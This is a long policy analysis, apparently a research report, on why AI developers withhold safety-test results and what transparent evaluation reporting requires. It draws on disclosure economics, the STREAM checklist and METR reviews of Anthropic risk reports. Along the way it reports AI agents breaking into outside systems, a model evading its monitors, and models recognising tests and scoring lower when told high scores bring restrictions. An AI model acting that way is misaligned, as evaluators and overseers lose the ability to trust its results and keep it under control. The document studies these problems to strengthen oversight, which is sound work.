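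This is a better argument than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. In September, Amodei had called for companies to slow down because he thinks AI is improving too fast for safety measures to keep up. If METR's evidence shows how one company doubled its speed, publishing it could help several others do the same, and the public would bear the added risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point on X but admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

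Anthropic also voluntarily gave METR access to some of its most sensitive data and let it announce, shortly before a planned stock market listing, that the company's research was accelerating in a way its own CEO considers dangerous. If companies come to expect politicians to obtain whatever an evaluator sees, they may show evaluators less. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

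Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing the committee's request to a confidential copy by Friday 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it in confidence with a parliamentary committee. He thought the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

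Most of White's objection doesn't apply to the new request, because the committee's members don't train AI models. A confidential copy would speed up other developers only if it leaked. Anthropic is also asking legislators to act on the report's subject. White's letter mentions an essay in which Amodei proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Members of Parliament can hardly judge such a limit without knowing how fast the process is going, how it is measured and how reliable the measurements are.

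Anthropic could still argue that the report might leak, which nobody could undo, and that the committee would need expert help to interpret evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found ambiguous. White's letter includes neither argument. In it, White praises the company's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, which has that expertise, but doesn't offer to show the institute the full report.

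The Seoul pledge to share more detail with trusted actors, such as a company's home government, gives the committee only modest support. Anthropic's home government is the US government, and a parliamentary committee isn't part of the British government either, so Byrne would have to persuade Anthropic that his committee counts as a trusted actor.

American legislators may be in a stronger position than Byrne, whose letter of 4 December is a request, because a subpoena would be a legal demand. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to ask for the full report, and supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

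## If disclosure costs little, why do companies withhold results?

Anthropic refused to give METR's evidence to Parliament because competitors might use it. That reason can't explain every missing result. Most developers in Wan and colleagues' index released their flagship models without risk test results, although competitors could have learned very little from those results.

Since about 1980, economists have studied when a firm will reveal what it knows about its own product. They started from the result that, under certain conditions, a firm will reveal almost everything even if no law requires it to.

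### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and got a higher price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number, even without any competitors.

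The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose many companies have each tested a model, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models. Customers pay more for a higher score, and they assume that a silent company has the average score of all silent companies. If every company kept quiet, that average would be 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. Once those companies publish, the silent ones average 25, and those above 25 gain by publishing too. The average then falls to 12.5, and so on, until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, finds the same result for a salesman and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

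Unravelling depends on companies telling the truth and on disclosure costing nothing to make or check. It also depends on customers knowing that the company has the result, caring about it, and thinking about why the company might keep quiet. People often don't think that hard. When an American law required standard nutrition labels on food, sales of high-fat salad dressings fell sharply, so shoppers evidently hadn't assumed the worst about bottles without labels.

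### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when disclosure isn't free. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general equation, which is easy to solve for the safety scores. Let disclosure cost every company 10 points, whatever its score, and let T be the score at which a company doesn't mind whether it publishes. A company at T gets T − 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent, customers give it the average of all scores below T, which is T/2. Therefore:

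T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20

A company with a score of 15 would get 5 by publishing and 10 by staying silent, so it stays silent. A company with a score of 25 would get 15 by publishing, so it publishes.

With evenly spread scores, T is always twice the cost. At a cost of 2, companies would withhold only scores below 4, while at a cost of 50 they would withhold them all. If disclosure costs little, companies should withhold only their very worst results. Better tests should also reduce withholding. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) cites a later finding by Verrecchia that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because silence then hurts them more.

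### When nobody knows whether there was a test

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. His best-known explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether the manager has any information to withhold.

Suppose disclosure is free again, but each company has only an even chance of having run the test, and a company that didn't run it can't prove that. Whether a company tested has nothing to do with how well it would score. Out of 1,000 companies, 500 have no score, and customers should expect 50 from them on average. Of the 500 that tested, the ones below T stay silent. There are 5T of them, and they average T/2. A company at the threshold doesn't mind whether it publishes if T equals the average for all silent companies:

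T = (500 × 50 + 5T × T/2) / (500 + 5T)

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T ≈ 41.4.

About 207 companies therefore withhold their scores, and another 500 have no score to disclose. Customers know that some of these 707 companies are withholding scores but not which ones, so they estimate each company's score at about 41 points.

A company can also face both problems at once. The last row of the table combines them, using the same method.

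| Cost of disclosure | Do customers know the company ran the test? | Scores that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | None above 0 |
| 10 points | Yes | Below 20 |
| None | No, there is an even chance | Below about 41 |
| 10 points | No, there is an even chance | Below about 52 |

### Which of these fits AI?

Smith would use the cost model when a firm clearly has the information, and Dye's model when outsiders can't be sure it does. In AI, nobody doubts that a leading developer has run the popular coding benchmarks on its new model, so a missing coding score looks bad. But outsiders often don't know whether a company has tested its internal models for sabotage. Google's delay in publishing safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro also left them unsure whether it had run the tests.

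Companies can also mislead people by publishing only their best results. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few of a salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a careful buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a developer runs 40 tests and publishes its five best scores, readers can make the same assumption about the other 35 only if they know those tests were run.

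Sellers may also prefer vague results. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose what information to provide, pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A developer's announcement that its model is below a capability threshold is much like a pass certificate, and it doesn't show how far below the threshold the model is.

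### Warnings that are also advertisements

A higher safety score is clearly better or worse, but a higher score on a dangerous capability may be neither. For example, a model's ability to write exploits might impress a customer and worry a regulator. If the developer doesn't disclose the score, the model may have done badly or alarmingly well. Smith mentions a 1990 disclosure model by Wagenhofer in which a firm discloses only moderate values, because very good news could provoke someone to act against the firm.

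A safety warning can also advertise a laboratory's capabilities. Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", according to Ding (2026). *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding's paper, analyses a laboratory that has found a danger and must decide whether to publish a warning. Defenders can use the warning to make an accident less likely, but a competitor may take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a lead has more to lose from this than one without, so it stays silent more often.

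In Ding's numerical example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories. The competitor gains by speeding up only if there is at least a 60% chance that a warning came from one of them. If the competitor always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would withhold their findings that the chance would fall below 60%, and the competitor would no longer gain by speeding up. The example reaches equilibrium when the competitor speeds up after about 61% of warnings. At that rate, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of other laboratories with one.

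The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out benchmark scores, which Anthropic published with its warning about Mythos. Ding also acknowledges that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release dates. But OpenAI has reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That is fairly good evidence that news of a competitor's success can change a company's plans, even when the news contains no technical details.

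### Competitors, courts and regulators

A company may worry about more than its competitors, because a bad result can frighten customers, help someone sue the company, or draw a regulator's attention.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and both companies voluntarily disclosed documents about it. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the European Commission's AI Office found these documents insufficient and asked for more. The article also mentions a lawsuit involving Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

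For a company with $20 billion in sales, a 3% fine would be $600 million. If publishing a result raised the chance of such a fine by two percentage points, the expected cost would be $12 million, more than the hypothetical competitor saved by getting the whole training recipe for hacking practice networks. The company's lawyers might reasonably worry about the regulator before competitors. But the European case suggests that disclosing too little can also attract a regulator's attention.

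Companies can easily blur these motives. Dye counts information as proprietary if disclosing it could change a firm's future earnings, calculated before deducting senior managers' pay. A test result that led to a lawsuit would qualify, even if it was useless to competitors and therefore unlikely to count as a trade secret. So a company can honestly call an embarrassing result "commercially sensitive", and readers may wrongly conclude that it would help a competitor.

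Outsiders could look for several kinds of evidence about which motive matters more, but none is conclusive because a company can have more than one motive.

| Evidence | If the company mainly fears competitors | If it mainly fears publicity, lawsuits or regulators |
|---|---|---|
| The results it withholds | Surprising successes, and results that reveal methods | Failures, such as attacks that its monitors missed |
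| Results that competitors could measure themselves | It has little reason to withhold them | It may still withhold bad ones |
| Confidential sharing | It would sooner tell a regulator than a competitor | It would sooner tell a competitor's safety staff than a regulator |
| Competitors catch up | It becomes more willing to publish | It stays silent |
| The law gives candid reports more protection | It changes little | It publishes more |

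The most useful evidence would be a full list of the tests a company ran. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator could keep confidential records of every test and compare them with what the company publishes. Suppose the records show that a company ran 100 tests and failed 20, and that it withheld 15 of the failures (75%) and 10 of the other 80 results (12.5%). Trade secrecy could explain that difference only if the failures revealed much more about the company's methods than the other results did.

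The evidence so far is mixed. Fear of competitors could explain Anthropic's cuts to METR's report, but not its vague "not yet by a factor of 2". OpenAI disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, even though this was unlikely to bring good publicity. Smith notes that managers in other industries also disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for keeping quiet.

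### A reason not to look

A company that must disclose whatever it finds may be less willing to look for risks. METR discussed this problem on 27 June 2025 in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it described as preliminary and below its usual publication standard. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wanted developers to share more about their training and about what their internal models can do, including models they never release. METR acknowledged that this could discourage developers from discovering risks and leak information to competitors. It suggested that some of the information might go only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

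Limited sharing is fairly good at preventing leaks to competitors. It does less to encourage testing, because a company that fears regulators may worry more about a confidential report to the government than about a public one that few people read.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but might not if it is mandatory. Without a disclosure rule, nobody believes a seller who claims not to have tested, so the seller may as well test and publish. With a rule, a seller who hasn't tested can truthfully say there is nothing to disclose.

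In the earlier safety-score example, when disclosure is free and half the companies have tested, an untested company gets about 41 points because customers suspect it of hiding something. A company that tests discloses its score if it is above 41, and otherwise stays silent and gets 41. Companies that test therefore average about 59 points, which makes testing worth roughly 17 points.

Now suppose the law makes every company disclose any score it has. Customers stop suspecting untested companies of hiding bad scores and treat them as if they had scored 50, the average. A company that tests is judged on its actual score, which also averages 50, so on average it gains nothing by testing. If a score below 20 also brought a lawsuit as damaging as losing 30 points, testing would leave the company 6 points worse off on average (0.2 × 30). The company would then do better not to test, which the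 law still allows.

The calculation assumes that a company has no idea how it will score. If companies skip the tests they expect to fail, customers should trust untested companies less, which gives companies some reason to test.

Stricter enforcement doesn't solve the problem. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that faces a fine if caught concealing information. In the model, stricter enforcement makes the firm report less selectively but also search for less information.

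How much this matters in AI depends on the test. A developer needs to know how well its model writes code in order to improve and sell it. It has much less commercial need to know whether the model would sabotage the developer's research, so a duty to disclose is more likely to discourage that test. A company can also avoid a bad result by running a weak test. If it gives the model few attempts, uses poor tools or stops early, it can accurately report a score that understates a dangerous ability. This may be a worse problem than skipped tests, since outsiders can at least notice when a test is missing.

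### What would help

Governments could require the tests as well as the disclosure. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, January 2025) argues that companies should at least test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely in-house. Such a rule would stop a company from skipping a test, but it would need to set a minimum for elicitation, such as the number of attempts and the tools. Otherwise, a careless test would satisfy it. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a planner can improve on the market's pass/fail tests by raising the standard. Raising the standard is harder in AI than for most products because a demanding test may be too easy a year later.

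Outside testers have less reason to avoid bad news, provided the company can't quietly end their work. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), any company could have left at any point without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company dropped out besides the four that took part. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

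Companies could also disclose which tests they did not run. This is probably the best place to start, because it costs little and reveals almost nothing to competitors. If customers knew which companies had tested, the score below which companies hide their results would fall from 41 to 0 when disclosure is free, and from 52 to 20 when it costs 10 points. Someone other than the company would have to write the list of tests in advance, and the company would have to report tests it abandoned halfway. A declaration wouldn't force anyone to test, but a customer or regulator could ask why a company had skipped a given test.

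Legal protection would reduce the cost of disclosure. For example, a law could stop people from using a company's own risk report to prove it was negligent, while still letting them sue over any harm. If this cut the cost from 10 points to 4, companies would hide only scores below 8, instead of those below 20. The protection shouldn't cover false reports or excuse a company that reports a danger and then does nothing about it. Courts could also hold companies liable for harm whether or not they knew about the danger.

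Encouraging warnings too much can raise the risk of an accident. In Ding's example, when a laboratory's benefit from publishing a warning rises from 4 to 7 units, the share of advanced laboratories that publish one rises from 18% to 33%. But the competitor then speeds up after every warning. Compared with having no warnings, warnings lower the chance of an accident by about 0.02 percentage points with the smaller benefit but raise it by about 0.08 points with the larger one.

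A confidential channel to defenders works better in the model. If the laboratory can use one alongside public warnings, with the reward at its lower level, the competitor speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and the chance of an accident falls by about 0.16 points. Some advanced laboratories switch to the confidential channel, where the competitor can't see their reports. In practice, someone would have to keep the reports confidential, which gets harder as more defenders receive them.

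## What must a report contain for a reader to judge it?

A company can publish a test result and still leave readers unable to judge it. Suppose a developer gives a model 50 hacking tasks, having decided beforehand to treat a success rate of 50% as dangerous. It could report the result in any of these ways:

- "The model is below the threshold."
- "The model scored 38%."
- "The model completed 19 of 50 tasks (95% interval about 26% to 52%, threshold 50%) with one attempt per task, and 29 of 50 when we allowed ten attempts."

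From the first version, a reader learns only the developer's verdict. The model may have completed no tasks or 24 of them.

A reader can compare a score of 38% with other models' scores on the same test. But they also need the threshold for concern to tell whether the score is reassuring, and the number of tasks to tell how much luck was involved.

The interval in the third version accounts for chance variation in the score. If the developer repeated the test many times with new sets of similar tasks and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate. The simplest formula is 0.38 ± 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 50), which gives 25% to 51%. A formula that works better for small tests gives 26% to 52%, and the table uses it to show how much the number of tasks affects the interval.

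| Tasks completed | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 38% | 14% to 69% |
| 19 of 50 | 38% | 26% to 52% |
| 76 of 200 | 38% | 32% to 45% |

With 50 tasks, the developer can't quite rule out a true success rate of 50%. With 200, it could.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, gives a similar example from the Canadian AI Safety Institute. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score has an interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly looks better, but the intervals overlap, so there may be no real difference.

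The ten-attempt figure matters even more, because the model completed 29 of the 50 tasks, or 58%, which is above the threshold. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model with a 38% chance on each attempt would complete 99% of them within ten attempts. It completed far fewer, so some tasks must be much harder for it than others, and it may be unable to complete the remaining 21.

A reader should use the success rate over ten attempts if the attacker's failures would go unnoticed, and the rate for a single attempt if the first failure would set off an alarm. A developer that writes only "below the threshold" has chosen between these rates without telling the reader which one it used.

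### Reasons to doubt a reassuring score

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for testers failing to bring out the model's best performance. Prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more time or extra training can improve performance, and someone who wants to misuse the model may try harder than the testers did.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured some of this effect for the UK AI Security Institute. They let models process far more tokens (units of text) than usual and submit further answers after the first. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added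 about as much. On a medical benchmark, a much larger limit added only 0.3 points.

Letting models submit more answers raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. These figures count a task as solved if any of the answers was right, which overstates the model's usefulness to someone who can't tell which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct and 9 when they didn't. A hacker can get that kind of feedback by running an exploit to see if it works, but someone planning a biological attack mostly has to do without it.

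In one set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that generous limit was too low to show their full ability. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores as a curve showing how performance rises with the computing power a model may use during the test. The upper end of the curve indicates what a well-funded attacker could do, and the lower end indicates what almost anyone could do.

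A low score can also result from a testing mistake. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a multiple-choice test that limited answers to five tokens. The service running GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so it answered all 2,189 requests with an error message. The scoring program searched the error messages for the letters A to D and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. A developer could publish its token limit at no commercial cost, and an outsider who saw the five-token limit might have caught the problem.

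Models can also recognise that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, these models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

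Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can tell it is being tested, not whether it wonders about this during a test or acts on it. There is some evidence of both. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking partway through a web research test, and Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicions that it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment test. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't show that Astra is more suspicious. In some experiments described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models scored lower on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions.

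Test awareness probably undermines behavioral tests the most, since a model could behave well only when it thinks it is being watched. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. After releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the model's system card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on test awareness.

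A developer can help readers judge its results by reporting how often a model said it suspected a test, and whether it did better or worse on those runs. These figures don't help competitors build models. The reported frequency is only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Finally, a test may be too easy to separate strong models, which researchers call saturation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a virology test. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version where the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later used their harder version, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than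 o1.

A saturated test also makes a high score hard to interpret. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with its refusals removed scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation, and Anthropic qualified the result partly because the test "appears saturated".

### The STREAM standard

A checklist can stop developers from leaving out details like these. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the design and grading of the test, elicitation, the scores, a comparison with human performance, and the interpretation of the results.

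One of the researchers had already written a checklist for reports of this kind. The three lead authors each expanded it, then merged their drafts. They revised the merged version after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two real reports, to check whether different readers would give similar grades.

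A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each criterion where it meets only the minimum. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, including how testers prompted the model and which tools it had. For full credit, the developer must also give the limits on time or text, explain how it designed the prompts, and describe any data it used for extra training. For uncertainty, the minimum is an interval, and full credit requires the number of times the developer ran the test.

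The most demanding criterion requires a developer to say what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it published these conditions or gave them to a credible outsider before testing. Otherwise it could look at the scores first and then decide they were fine.

Even the longest version of the hacking result would be incomplete by this standard because it omits an example task, the model version, the safeguards that were on, and human experts' results on the same tasks. STREAM doesn't yet cover hacking tests, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

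Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, used it to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports before STREAM existed. Because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, there were 23 to grade. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were not met by any.

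The individual reports met fewer criteria than those totals suggest. The Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria on its best-reported test, while the Gemini report did so for no more than 5 of 19 on any test. But of the three, only the Gemini report gave intervals for its virology scores. Each company could therefore improve its reporting by copying what the others did better.

Google's Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest, though the virology comparison is loose because the humans took the harder version of that test. Google could have included these scores without revealing anything commercially sensitive, and they make the model look about as good as an expert rather than just somewhat better than the last model.

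None of the three reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or conditions that would have overturned its conclusion. Developers may withhold questions because publishing them could create security risks or contaminate future tests, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends publishing one with the dangerous parts removed. Reed and colleagues suggest that elicitation details might help attackers or be commercially valuable.

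The table lists what STREAM requires and marks what a competitor might learn about the developer's methods or plans. The marks are a judgement and aren't part of the standard.

| What the developer should report | Does it reveal methods or plans? |
|---|---|
| The threat, the ability tested, and the scores that would rule danger in or out | No |
| An example question and answer | No, though some details might help an attacker |
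| The number and format of the tasks, and who or what graded the answers | No |
| The model version and the safeguards active during the test | Rarely, unless the version is still secret |
| Limits on attempts, time and text | Very little, perhaps a hint about running costs |
| Prompts, tools and extra training used for the test | Yes, some of these could be products or training methods |
| Average or best scores, intervals, number of runs, and results under other conditions | No |
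| How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison | No |
| The conclusion, what would have changed it, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements | No, though it may be embarrassing |
| How performance may improve soon, and when a model might reach a threshold | Yes, it can reveal release plans |

Only two of the ten rows raise a serious commercial problem, and the problem in the last row is easy to overlook. In the sample answer that accompanies the standard, an imaginary developer gives the quarter of its next release and predicts how much better the model will be, which is information a competitor would want. A real developer could give a rougher forecast, or share the precise one privately.

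STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive or proprietary details without losing credit if the developer shares them with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The report must then include a statement from the third party about what it saw. For elicitation, the statement might confirm that the testers followed good practice, so that readers don't have to rely only on the developer's word even though they can't see the prompts.

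### What evaluators may keep back

The Canadian guidance applies to any AI test and to anyone who runs one. At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to share:

- what the test is for, and which uses of the model it applies to
- the method
- the model version and its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

A reader should know whether the evaluator works for the developer or depends on it for access. STREAM's criteria don't include this information, and disclosing it doesn't harm the developer commercially.

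ISED also names three kinds of material to withhold, and trade secrets aren't among them. The first is test questions that contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. The second is findings that would show people how to get around a model's safeguards. The third is a large part of each test, which evaluators should keep private because published questions can end up in training data.

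Like the Frontier Model Forum, the institute would give trusted bodies more detail than the public, and would give developers the details of any weakness they need to fix. But an evaluator may have reason to withhold some details from the developer. SecureBio, which runs private biological tests for AI companies, gives them only overall statistics so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks. It also publishes its own assessments alongside the companies' reports so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

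### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows how a conclusion can be right even though the published evidence doesn't support it. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom, according to Anthropic, believed the model met the threshold.

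METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examines the survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The results would therefore have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 1% or 40%, which is not a very low risk.

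Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey, because an employee who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer never gets the chance to correct it.

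One of the five never gave an answer below 50%. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. It left the objection out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct this.

The wording may have influenced the answers too. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because its own experiments with software developers had suggested that they can't.

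Even with a better survey, Anthropic's reasoning would still have had a gap, because a model that can't completely replace researchers could still speed up research dangerously. For example, AI might do all the programming and run and analyse all the experiments while people choose only the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. A reader in February had neither METR's review nor those months of experience.

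Most of the improvements METR recommended for the survey would be harmless to publish. It wanted more participants, neutral wording, a description of how much each participant had used the model, and either an answer option such as "below 1%" or a free choice of percentage. Anthropic had shared the survey questions with METR privately, but they contained nothing that would help a competitor train a model.

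METR also suggested tracking how efficient Anthropic's algorithms were becoming and how much it spent on AI research. These measures would be much better evidence than opinions, but they are much closer to trade secrets. When METR got estimates of algorithmic progress that autumn, it had to leave them out of its November report.

### A rule for redactions

For such evidence, a developer should at least describe what it has cut. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR judged five redactions by asking:

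- what kind of material Anthropic had removed
- whether the stated reason was right
- whether the cut struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the missing material mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. One of the four contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but that none of the cuts greatly reduced the public's understanding of the risk.

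Readers can't judge whether a redaction strikes the right balance, because they haven't seen the removed material. For every redaction, the developer should say what kind of material it removed, why, and whether any conclusion depends on it. An outside reviewer who has seen the full text should confirm that last point, because the developer has an interest in saying that no conclusion does. METR has confirmed this for a whole report in one sentence, and its November table of what it could and couldn't discuss went further.

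Suppose the testers in the hacking example had given the model a special tool for its ten attempts. The developer could write: "We removed the design of one tool because it is an unreleased product. The model completed 29 of 50 tasks with the tool and 24 without it, so our finding that the model can exceed the 50% threshold depends on it." Competitors would learn that a useful tool exists, but not how to build it. Readers would know that the most worrying result depends on a tool they can't examine, and how much the tool raised the score.

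## When should results be disclosed?

A complete report can still arrive too late. If a government learns in August what a model could already do in May, it has lost three months in which it might have warned people or asked for better security. But an earlier report would reveal to competitors what the company plans to release in August.

Suppose a developer trains a model from January to April, and its staff start using the model widely on 1 May. On 1 June, specialists find that the model has crossed the developer's threshold for cyber attack. The developer publishes a report on all its models at the end of each quarter, and it releases this model on 1 August. The developer could disclose what it knows at any of six moments.

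| Moment | What the company knows | What a government could still do | What a competitor could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Its schedule, its budget of computing power, a forecast of the model's ability and a plan for testing | Reserve testers and help protect the data centre | Over seven months' notice of a release, and an idea of the cost |
| During training | The loss so far, and scores from unfinished versions | Ask for stronger security if the model is doing better than forecast | A sign of whether the training is going well |
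| Start of internal use, 1 May | Early test results, perhaps without much elicitation | Run its own tests, and ask how the company monitors the model | Three months' notice that a better model exists |
| Threshold crossed, 1 June | That the model has a dangerous ability | Warn likely targets, and question the safeguards before release | Two months' notice, and proof that the ability is achievable |
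| Quarterly report, 30 June | The same, plus another month's experience of using the model | Much the same, with a month less to do it | One month's notice |
| Release, 1 August | Full test results, and how well the safeguards work | Limit the damage if something is wrong | Very little that it couldn't learn by using the model |

### Before and during training

Before training there are no test results, but there are plans and forecasts. Belfield suggests that companies share:

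- when they expect training to begin and end
- how much computing power they expect to use
- how capable they expect the model to be, and whether it might approach a threshold
- who will test it, with what support and for how many weeks

Companies already have this information, so writing it down would add little to the cost of training. Testing institutes could use it to plan their work, and a government could use it to prepare its cyber defences. The government could also check the figures against one another. Suppose a company plans to run 100,000 chips for 120 days, and each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, for a total of about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company had told the government to expect ten times as many, at least one of the figures must be wrong.

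Belfield expects companies may call the dates, the computing power and the capability forecast commercially sensitive. Competitors could use the dates to guess when the model will come out, and hurry to release their own first. Computing power is a large part of the cost of training, so disclosing it would give competitors some idea of what the company spends. Belfield doesn't consider this a decisive objection, because schools, job centres and many others could use the same information to prepare.

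He thinks companies are unlikely to object to publishing their testing plans, since they include the same information in system cards after training. Publishing the plans early would also let outsiders check whether a company did the testing it promised. A competitor might work out a release date from the testing schedule, but the company could avoid this by giving the number of weeks instead of dates.

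Once training starts, the company can compare its forecast with the loss and with scores from unfinished versions of the model. It has good reason not to publish these results, since they would show competitors whether an expensive project was succeeding and would soon be out of date as the model changed. A government could use them to ask for better security if the model was turning out much more capable than expected, since, as METR points out, stopping the training would not end the risk of theft.

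### Why release is a poor trigger

Companies and outside evaluators have concentrated on testing models before release. METR compares this to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, and can do so before release if thieves steal it, staff misuse it, or it sabotages the company's research. METR therefore prefers to compare such models to dangerous pathogens, which researchers have to secure long before anyone puts their work to use.

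In the example, the company uses the model internally for three months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before its announcement.

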